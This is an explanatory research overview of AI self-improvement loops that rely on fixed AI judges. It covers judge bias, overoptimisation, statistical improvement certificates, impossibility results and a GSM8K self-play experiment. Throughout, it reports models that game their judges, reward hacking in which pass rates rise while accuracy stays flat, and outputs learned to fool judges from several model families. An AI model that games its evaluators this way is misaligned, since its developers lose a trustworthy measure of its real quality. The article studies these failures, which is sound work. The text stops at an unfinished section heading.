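# When guaranteed improvement only means improvement in the eyes of a fixed judge

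## What the judge measures in a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, scores the changed versions and keeps those that score better. The changes can be to the system's weights, its written instructions or the program code around it. Software tests can score a coding system, but no such test exists for an essay, a piece of medical advice or a research plan. Developers often use an AI model to score these, called a judge (or a verifier in some papers). The judge is fixed if its model, instructions and rule for accepting a change all stay the same while the system it scores changes.

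*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a simple loop in which a small language model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The system tries each version on a set of test items, and the best of the four replaces the current instruction if it does better.

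Hu and Tang scored the test items against answer keys. If an AI judge replaces the answer key, the loop runs as before, but the judge's scores now determine which version survives, and so define what the loop is working towards. The same scores, plotted round by round, also serve as the evidence that the system got better. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues say that tests in general define progress as well as measure it.

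If the loop keeps a rewrite because the judge overrated it, the log records the error as progress. The entry looks the same as one for a rewrite that deserved its score, and no later step compares the score with anything else, so running the loop for longer cannot expose the mistake. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the statistical point that answer quality and the judge's preferences about presentation are perfectly confounded in the judge's comparisons, so any attempt to separate them relies on an added assumption. A formal guarantee of improvement does not help if it only covers the judge's score.

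### Quality, bias and noise

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, split the score that a judge gives a candidate $c$ into three parts:

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

Here $u$ is the target quality, the property the loop exists to improve, such as correctness. The judge bias $b$ is systematic error, the part that would come back if the judge scored the same candidate again. The last term is random noise. When a new version replaces an old one, the gain in the log is therefore

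$$[u(\text{new}) - u(\text{old})] + [b(\text{new}) - b(\text{old})] + \text{noise}.$$

The first bracket is the real gain. The rest is judge-specific gain, the part of the rise that no rise in quality matches.

For example, if there is no noise, a draft A with quality 6 and bias 0 scores 6. A draft B with quality 5 scores 7 if it has a feature the judge overrates by 2 points. A loop that compares the two will replace A with B and report a gain of 1, even though quality fell by 1.

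If the judge overrates both drafts by 2, the scores become 8 and 7, and the loop correctly keeps A. Overrating every draft by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons, because the error cancels. For the same reason, a constant bias cannot create a false gain over time. A bias misleads the loop only if it differs between candidates, and it has to grow to keep misleading over many rounds.

Selection tends to make the bias grow, because a rule that keeps high scorers favours high bias as well as high quality. If quality stays flat while the survivors' bias rises by half a point a round, scores will rise by 5 points in ten rounds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes what this can look like in code review, where AI judges over-reward idiomatic naming, clean structure and descriptive comments, and under-weight defects that can be found only by reasoning about what the program will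 do. The paper calls leniency a consistent direction of error, which an optimiser can exploit. In the formula, the exploitable part is the link between bias and surface features, since a model can always add more comments.

Many judges give a verdict of right or wrong instead of a mark. For these judges, it is important to track the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accept as right. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. A model that answers half its questions correctly will appear to get 60%. If it improves to 60%, it will appear to get 68%, so a steady false-positive rate makes a 10-point gain look like 8 points. But if the model stays at 50% and learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 40% of the time, its apparent accuracy rises from 60% to 70% even though its real accuracy has not changed. Statistical correction does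 not automatically fix this. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a correction which assumes the judge errs equally on two models can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence.

Noise also produces false gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze a loop that tries 99 changes, none of them better than the starting system. If the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the loop will accept about four changes on average and report a gain of 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Hu and Tang measured the effect in practice, using answer keys so that judge bias played no part. After a run on 16 reused test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on fresh items; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A larger test set therefore reduces the error from noise, but not the error from bias, because the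 judge overrates the same features on every item.

### Four ways to optimise against a judge

The simplest method is best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score without changing the model.

Preference training adjusts the model's weights to reflect the judge's choices. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge marks the better answer in each pair, and the developers train the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other.

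Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a rule for producing answers, and adjusts it over many steps towards answers that get high rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm normalises each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes any bias in the judge that all the answers share, but it leaves the harmful part of the judge's error, which varies from answer to answer.

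Search over prompts or code edits the text that the system runs on and leaves the weights unchanged, as in Hu and Tang's loop. They also tested two widely used prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation items, validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

### From Constitutional AI to the loops of 2026

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels for harmfulness with AI feedback. A language model read two answers to a harmful request, together with one of 16 written principles, and picked the less harmful answer. It made 182,831 such comparisons. The team mixed these with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They wanted to supervise AI with fewer but better human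 judgments, and to change the objective without collecting new labels each time.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in fresh conversations and preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human harm labels. This comparison did not depend on the AI feedback, so errors in that feedback could not inflate the result. Over-trained models, however, answered harmful prompts too harshly or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

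Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had measured the effect a couple of months earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The team needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so it used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. It then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

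For best-of-N selection the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and everything past that point makes the answers worse while the proxy score still improves. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on runs with N up to 1,000 and then used it to predict a run with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

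They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers drifting away from those the proxy was trained on. A proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In their explanation, simple noise alone could not cause the fall. The gold score would still rise with the proxy score, but more slowly, because selection would partly favor answers the proxy overrated by chance. Their gold model is also an AI model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

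Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with current models and studied how the attainable gain depends on data. The gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing damage. More data raises the maximum gain, but slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the maximum requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

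In these set-ups the reward model stayed frozen during optimisation. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained judge its own answers, so the judge changed every round. They started from Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. In each round the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and marked each answer out of five, averaging over three attempts. The highest and lowest marked answers became a preference pair for training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first self-scored round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

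Over three versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, while average answer length rose from 1,092 to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the result, since estimated quality is known to rise with length. Some evidence suggests a real gain: the model's rankings of answers moved closer to human rankings (from 78.7% of pairs in agreement to 81.7%), and a blind human comparison on 50 instructions gave results consistent with GPT-4's, though the raters were the researchers themselves. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with answer keys, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first version and the third. The higher win rate most likely reflects both better answers and longer ones, but these figures do not show how much each contributed. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward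 hacking, or raising the score by exploiting errors in how it is computed, could occur in their loop.

Self-improvement loops are now common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. The systems revise their own answers, rewrite the software around them, train on data they generated, and carry out AI research. For open-ended work such as clinical advice and creative writing, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on rubrics as increasingly the default method. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and a judge usually decides whether an answer meets each one.

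In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 34 of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving used the system's own judgment or a model judge to steer the loop. Across all 90, counting every kind of signal, the headline result came wholly from the signal that steered the loop in 8 studies and partly from it in 21. These counts may be too low. An AI assistant did most of the coding of the studies, and the overlap was more frequent in a random sample that people checked (45% of studies) than in the rest (28%).

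### Why developers use AI judges

The main reason to use an AI judge is cost. An AI judge is orders of magnitude cheaper than a human annotator, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also cites scale and quick iteration. The alternatives for open-ended tasks are poor as well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) lists human annotation, which is expensive to get during training, very large ready-made datasets, and learned reward models, which are themselves prone to reward hacking.

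Judges also often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu cites agreement of around 80% from the early work that established the method. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, human annotators agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time and with one another 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports judge–human agreement within the range of human–human agreement on all three of its measures. Human graders are not always better than judges, either. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), auditors checked both on conversations with business agents, and which one graded better depended on the aspect they looked at and when.

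*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that AI judges generally picked the same best system as medical specialists but ranked the others differently. Even the two judges that agreed most with the specialists had average correlations with them of only 0.467 and 0.267.

Even a high agreement figure describes only answers that were not selected to get high scores from the judge, and a loop's selection changes which answers the judge scores. The figure also counts errors without showing whether they tend in one direction. Scattered errors may do little harm because they partly average out over many examples, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards. Errors that tend in one direction do not average out, and adding judges may not help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing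 information* (2026), four AI judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether AI answers handled missing information properly. All four judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points.

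## The Statistical Gödel Machine and the limits of its certificate

The strictest rule a self-improvement loop could follow is to change nothing without a proof that the change helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that follows this rule. It runs a problem solver, which acts in the world, alongside a proof searcher, which tries out rewrites of the machine's own code, including the searcher itself. The machine switches to a rewrite only if the searcher proves a "target theorem", which states that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The designer writes the formula for utility in advance, typically as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

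If the machine leaves its code unchanged, the searcher keeps running, so the target theorem also compares the rewrite with anything better the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber used this to show that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility formula and assuming its axioms are consistent.

Those axioms have to describe the hardware, the environment, the initial code, and the costs and rewards. They are enough to prove some improvements. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, which is worth having whatever the exact utilities are. But if a loop proposes a lower learning rate for a neural network, or one more sentence in its instructions, the benefit depends on how the network's weights respond to data, and nobody has axioms that could prove it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and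 colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to obtaining the model and the proof for a complex learning system. Noise is not the main obstacle, since the axioms can include probabilities. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to pass over some real improvements, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The proof also covers only the utility formula. If the formula leaves out something people care about, the machine can prove its target theorem and still make things worse.

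### Replacing the proof with a test

Wu and colleagues keep the requirement for a certificate but replace the proof with a statistical test. Their protocol compares a candidate with the incumbent, the version currently in use. Each version gets a score between 0 and 1 on each task, and its declared score $\bar r$ is the average over a stated distribution of tasks. The quantity to test is

$$\mu = \bar r(\text{candidate}) - \bar r(\text{incumbent}).$$

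A change is non-improving if $\mu \le 0$, which includes changes that do nothing.

The loop can generate and screen candidates in any way, using development data. Once it picks one, the protocol freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test. It then reserves an error allowance $\alpha_k$ for the $k$-th attempt before anyone sees a result. It draws fresh tasks, runs both versions on each and records the difference in scores. If the differences are convincing enough, the candidate replaces the incumbent; otherwise the incumbent stays. The attempt uses up its allowance either way, and the next round of proposals starts from the current incumbent.

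One of the tests works like a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ on each comparison, so after $n$ comparisons with score differences $X_1, \dots, X_n$ it holds

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets make no money on average, and the chance that a starting stake of one unit ever grows to $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$ (Ville's inequality). With an allowance of $\alpha_k = 0.025$, the candidate passes when the stake reaches 40. The bound covers the whole test, so the loop can check the running total and stop early without invalidating the result.

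The chance of accepting a useless change grows with every attempt, so the protocol requires the allowances to add up to no more than a budget $\delta$. One suitable choice is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first three allowances are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the sum stays within 0.05 however long the loop runs.

Theorem 1 of the paper then states that

$$\Pr(\text{the loop ever accepts a non-improving change}) \le \delta.$$

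The proof uses a union bound. Given everything that happened before attempt $k$, a non-improving candidate passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The chance that the loop ever accepts a non-improving candidate is therefore at most the sum of the $\alpha_k$, which is at most $\delta$. The attempts do not need to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on what the loop accepted earlier.

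As a corollary, if accepted candidates are the only changes to the system, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every accepted change raises the declared score, so the score never falls. Neither result guarantees that the loop will accept anything, since a gate that rejects every candidate satisfies both.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **One unchanged score.** The scoring rule and the distribution of tasks stay the same for the whole run. If developers replace the judge, the corollary covers only the period before the replacement.
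- **A protected evaluator.** No candidate can edit the scoring code, get at the confirmation data or reset the error budget. The protocol therefore cannot rewrite its own verifier, whereas Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite its proof searcher.
- **Valid sampling.** The protocol draws the confirmation tasks after freezing the candidate. They can come from a fixed pool that earlier attempts also used, but then the certificate is about that pool and not about new tasks.

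Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this gate in a larger design for coding agents and explains how the assumptions can fail. The theorems require the training data and the evaluator to be independent of the agent, but a self-evolving agent may produce its own training data and even its own evaluator. The guarantee then no longer holds, although the agent may still improve. Sengupta leaves open whether the combined loop is safe. The live coding runs did not include this gate because it took too long.

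### What the gate gains and costs

Wu and colleagues tested the protocol on a problem where they could calculate the true value of every change. The system approximates 36 integrals with Simpson's rule, and the loop adjusts how many intervals the rule uses. The score is the share of approximations within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 loops for each of two tolerances, with 40 proposals per loop.

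| Tolerance | Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | Better on 8 comparisons | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| $10^{-3}$ | Separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| $10^{-3}$ | Shared error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| $10^{-4}$ | Better on 8 comparisons | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| $10^{-4}$ | Separate 5% test each time | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
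| $10^{-4}$ | Shared error budget | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |

At the looser tolerance, proper testing prevented many bad changes and raised the final score by nearly two points, but required about nine times as many comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, it had no benefit. The shared budget that the theorem requires did no better than separate 5% tests at either tolerance.

The budget made more difference in simulations with artificial gains and losses. The share of runs that accepted at least one non-improving change was 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests and 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. But nearly all the errors the budget prevented were changes with no effect, and its stricter tests also blocked useful changes. When the largest available improvement was 0.10, the budgeted loop accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 with separate tests.

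They also trained an image classifier under the protocol. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws and passed. The second scored 0.43 points higher on development images but 0.02 points lower on the fresh draws, so the gate rejected it. The accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4% on images that played no part in selection. The score was agreement with known labels, so a certificate about the score was also a certificate about accuracy.

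### The same certificate with a biased judge

Now suppose an AI judge supplies the scores. The developers freeze the judge, keep candidates away from it and draw fresh tasks, so every assumption still holds. But the declared score is quality plus judge bias, and the test measures only their sum.

Take a change that lowers average quality by 0.02 and raises average bias by 0.06. The declared score rises by $\mu = 0.04$. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many paired comparisons are enough to certify a gain of this size. For a simple test with a fixed sample size, error allowance $\alpha$ and at most a probability $\beta$ of missing the gain, it is

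$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives

$$n > \frac{2}{0.04^2}\,(1.921+1.517)^2 \approx 14{,}800.$$

So about 14,800 comparisons are enough to certify this harmful change with at least 90% probability. Accepting it does not count as an error under Theorem 1, because the declared score did rise.

Collecting more data makes the outcome worse because, as with a larger test set, it reduces noise but not bias. With 30,000 comparisons, the chance of rejecting the change is at most about 1 in 7,000 by the same calculation. With a small sample, the change would have been rejected more often, for lack of evidence.

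The error budget doesn't prevent the harm from adding up either. If the loop found ten such changes in a row, the declared score would rise by 0.4 while quality fell by 0.2, and the corollary would hold at every step. The shrinking allowances only increase the number of comparisons needed to certify later changes, to about 23,000 for the tenth. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that budget accounting alone cannot repair a misspecified objective.

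A guarantee about quality needs a further assumption about how wrong the judge can be. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out what such an assumption would provide. They study agents that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model, and they require any AI judge to keep the same version, instructions and settings. Suppose the score is never more than $\epsilon$ away from what the designer really wants, on any task and for any output. A certified gain of $\gamma$ then implies a true gain of at least

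$$\gamma - 2\epsilon.$$

The factor of two is there because the judge might underrate the old version by $\epsilon$ and overrate the new one by the same amount. In the example above, the average bias could have moved from −0.03 to +0.03. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the formula gives $0.04 - 0.06 = -0.02$, which equals the loss in quality.

This result is more reassuring over a long run than over a single step, because the deduction applies only once between the first version and the last. If $\epsilon$ were 0.03, no more than 0.06 of the total rise could be judge-specific, and ten harmful changes of this kind would be impossible. But $\epsilon$ is hard to establish, because the bound has to cover every output, including ones the loop has yet to produce. Average agreement with human graders on today's outputs doesn't establish such a bound. For a judge that only answers right or wrong, one wrong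 verdict makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1, so the formula guarantees nothing.

### Why no automatic gate accepts exactly the true improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can test perfectly for true improvement if it must always reach a decision. This limits how far we can avoid these problems by testing for true improvement instead of a rise in an imperfect score.

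In this model, agents are computer programs. A gate is also a program, which takes the current agent and a candidate and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it accepts only true improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The true score can be as simple as 1 if the agent eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a sound and complete gate exists, and the current agent is a program that just outputs 0. We can then write a candidate that contains the gate's code. When the candidate runs, it computes the gate's decision about the candidate itself, then outputs 0 if the decision is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject".

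If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no better than the current agent, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is a true improvement, so the gate is not complete. Both cases lead to a contradiction. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

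Several natural ways out also fail:

- **Search.** The gate could aim only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, without classifying every candidate. The same trick works against it, even if it can read the code that generates the list.
- **Randomness.** A gate could flip coins and be wrong at most a third of the time. But a program could then work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely decision, which would give a perfect gate without randomness.
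- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that uses input from a person, since a person is not a program of this kind. Moser and colleagues therefore see a case for basing some decisions on evidence from outside the loop, though their theorem doesn't show that people would decide correctly.

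The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Schmidhuber's machine is sound with respect to its utility formula, but as a result it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not contradict the statistical version, which isn't claimed to find every improvement, tolerates a small chance of error and replaces the true score with a declared one. Moser and colleagues note that their result for single gates is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what other programs compute. Their theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular loop fails.

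Real loops also have time limits and finite lists of proposals, which restore a weaker form of the guarantee. If the score counts only answers given within $T$ steps, the gate can run every candidate for $T$ steps and compare the results. The self-referential candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, so it could not finish in time. The gate is then sound and will find an improvement if the list contains one, but both guarantees apply only to the timed score.

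Moser and colleagues construct a run in which the timed score rises in every round while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the first agent solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its true score is 10 but its timed score is 0. In every round, the next agent solves one of the slow tasks quickly and gives a wrong answer on another. After five rounds, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5.

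This example is closer to the problem of a fixed judge than the impossibility theorem is. It involves no self-reference and no attempt to fool the gate. The time limit works like a biased judge because slow correct answers earn no credit, and each round shifts the bias by two tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. That works because the developers know which setting causes the error, but an AI judge has no single setting that would remove an unknown preference for, say, confident wording.

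### Guarantees for a model that rewards itself

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a loop in which a model supplies its own reward. The reward for an answer is its log-probability, the logarithm of how likely the model was to write it. In each round the model writes pairs of answers, and training shifts it towards the one in each pair that it was already more likely to write. This reward is simpler than the marks in Yuan and colleagues' loop, so the guarantees don't directly cover their system.

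Let $y^*_T$ be the answer that the final model, after $T$ rounds, considers most likely for a given prompt. The main theorem limits how often the model gives this answer a probability of $1-\eta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is

$$\Pr\left[\pi_T(y^*_T) \le 1-\eta\right] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\eta\sqrt n}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}})^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

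Here $n$ is the number of pairs per round, and $\kappa_0$ measures the initial model's uncertainty as the average of one divided by the probability of its top answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so an uncertain initial model stops mattering fairly soon. The remainder falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem assumes that the class of models being trained contains the best solution to the training objective. It also assumes that the top answer's probability is always at least $p_{\min} > 0$, and that its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma > 0$.

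None of these assumptions involves a correct answer. A "failure" in the theorem is a prompt on which the model isn't confident enough in its own favourite answer, so a model that is confidently wrong on every prompt has a failure rate of zero. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the bound measures the same kind of confidence in every round.

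If training reaches the exact optimum in each round, it raises every answer's probability to some power greater than one and rescales the results, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. For example, if the model gives a wrong answer 60% probability and the right one 40%, and each round squares the probabilities, the wrong answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The theorem's guarantee holds, but the model gets worse. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same training would have helped.

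The guarantee therefore tracks correctness only if we also assume that the model's most likely answer is usually right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) makes this assumption explicit for a related method, in which the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. The paper proves that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

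Their experiments mostly fit this picture. They trained a small open model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward based on its average log-probability per token. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only 3 cases; in the other 22 it strengthened the initial preference, right or wrong. On a large problem set, majority-vote training at first did as well as training on the true answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found only delayed this decline to around 1,000 training steps.

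But reinforcing wrong answers can sometimes improve results on other problems. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. They argue that training made the model more decisive in general, which helped on problems where its confidence matched correctness.

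*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong self-generated labels cause the collapse. The experiment compared training on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones masked out. With unfiltered votes, the share of correct votes began to decline before performance, which had initially risen, fell sharply. Masking the wrong votes kept training stable, but it required an answer key, so the stable version did not rely on the model's judgment alone.

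## Self-play on school mathematics with the model as its own judge

Developers can also keep an answer key out of training and use it only to audit the result. Zhou did this in a July 2026 experiment on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model lost accuracy. A model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family answered the problems, judged its own answers without the key and trained on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

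The main runs used the 4-billion-parameter (4B) version of Qwen3. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge read the question, the working and the final answer, and scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Zhou then paired an answer that passed with one that failed on the same question, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

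The judge's instructions look sensible. They describe a strict grader that ignores any instructions inside the answer and solves the problem independently if it has no answer key. But the judge could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), which left it little room to solve the problem.

For the audit, the model answered 1,319 test questions not used in training, and a program compared each final answer with the key. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so there is little room for dispute about which are right. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward. Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds.

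### How far a pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ its false-positive rate. The pass rate is then $pt + (1-p)f$. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)f - p(1-t).$$

The gap widens when wrong answers pass and narrows when right answers fail. Since $f$ and $t$ cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most $1-p$.

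In Zhou's main runs the gap grew from 0.52 to 0.74, and its ceiling at an accuracy of 0.20 is 0.80. The difference between $t$ and $f$, which measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, ended at 0.06. Putting these figures into the formula gives $f \approx 0.93$ and $t \approx 0.99$, so by the end a wrong answer was almost as likely to pass as a right one.

The ceiling holds for any judge, because no pass rate can exceed 1. It shows where a large false gain is possible, but not whether one will occur. If a model gets 93% of its answers right, even a judge that accepts everything overstates the model's accuracy by only 7 points.

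Zhou also ran the loop on four sizes of Qwen3, with an audit of 128 questions that were somewhat easier than the full test set.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

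The larger models were more accurate, so their largest possible gap was smaller, but their actual gap came closer to it. The gap reached 76% of its largest possible size for the 1.7B model and 87% to 93% for the other three.

### Whether the answers or the judge changed

When one model both writes and marks the answers, its pass rate can rise because training made the answers more convincing or because it made the model a more lenient marker. To find out which, Zhou used a frozen judge, whose weights did not change during training, to score answers from before and after. The frozen judge also accepted more of the later wrong answers, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

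Zhou also tested whether this kind of training raises pass rates whatever the reward, for instance by making answers tidier. A control run used the same training method but chose the preference pairs by exact match with the answer key. The pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation in the main runs.

Accuracy did not improve in the control run either. Even with perfect feedback, the model learned almost nothing in two short rounds, so we can't infer from this experiment how much a judge's errors would offset real progress in a loop where such progress was possible.

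The inflation appeared on test questions the model had never trained on. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) separates hacks tied to one answer from hacks tied to a form of answer, and finds that only the second kind spreads beyond the training set. So Zhou's model must have learned some general way of writing answers that the judge tends to accept.

### Judges from other model families

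Judges from other developers also accepted many of the wrong answers, which suggests that the model had not just learned to exploit a quirk of Qwen3. Zhou had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B score the same answers. After training, Llama accepted 57% of the wrong ones, and Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76% before training. A larger Qwen3 judge (14B) accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the original judge had accepted.

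Training created many of these shared errors. All three families newly accepted 255 answers after training, and in 117 of those cases none of the three judges had accepted the model's earlier answer.

Zhou then combined the three families in a panel that accepts an answer only if every judge does. The panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three seeds. In its strictest seed it accepted 55%, only two points lower than the Llama judge alone. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 47%, so shared errors account for about 8 points of the failure, and most of it came from each judge being too lenient.

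Using the panel as the training reward made things worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no role in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Training a Qwen policy against the Llama judge alone also left a gap, of 0.40.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found something similar on GSM8K with a different reward rule. The reward was the average confidence that the answer was right, taken over four models from different families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the panel's reward kept rising.

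These results are compatible with those in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), although the two seem to conflict. That study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found that judges from another family improved results more than a model checking its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. However, the answers in that study had not been optimized to win a judge's approval. A judge from a different family can be better on ordinary answers and still fail on answers from a policy trained on a judge's verdicts.

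### The argument that no vote escapes

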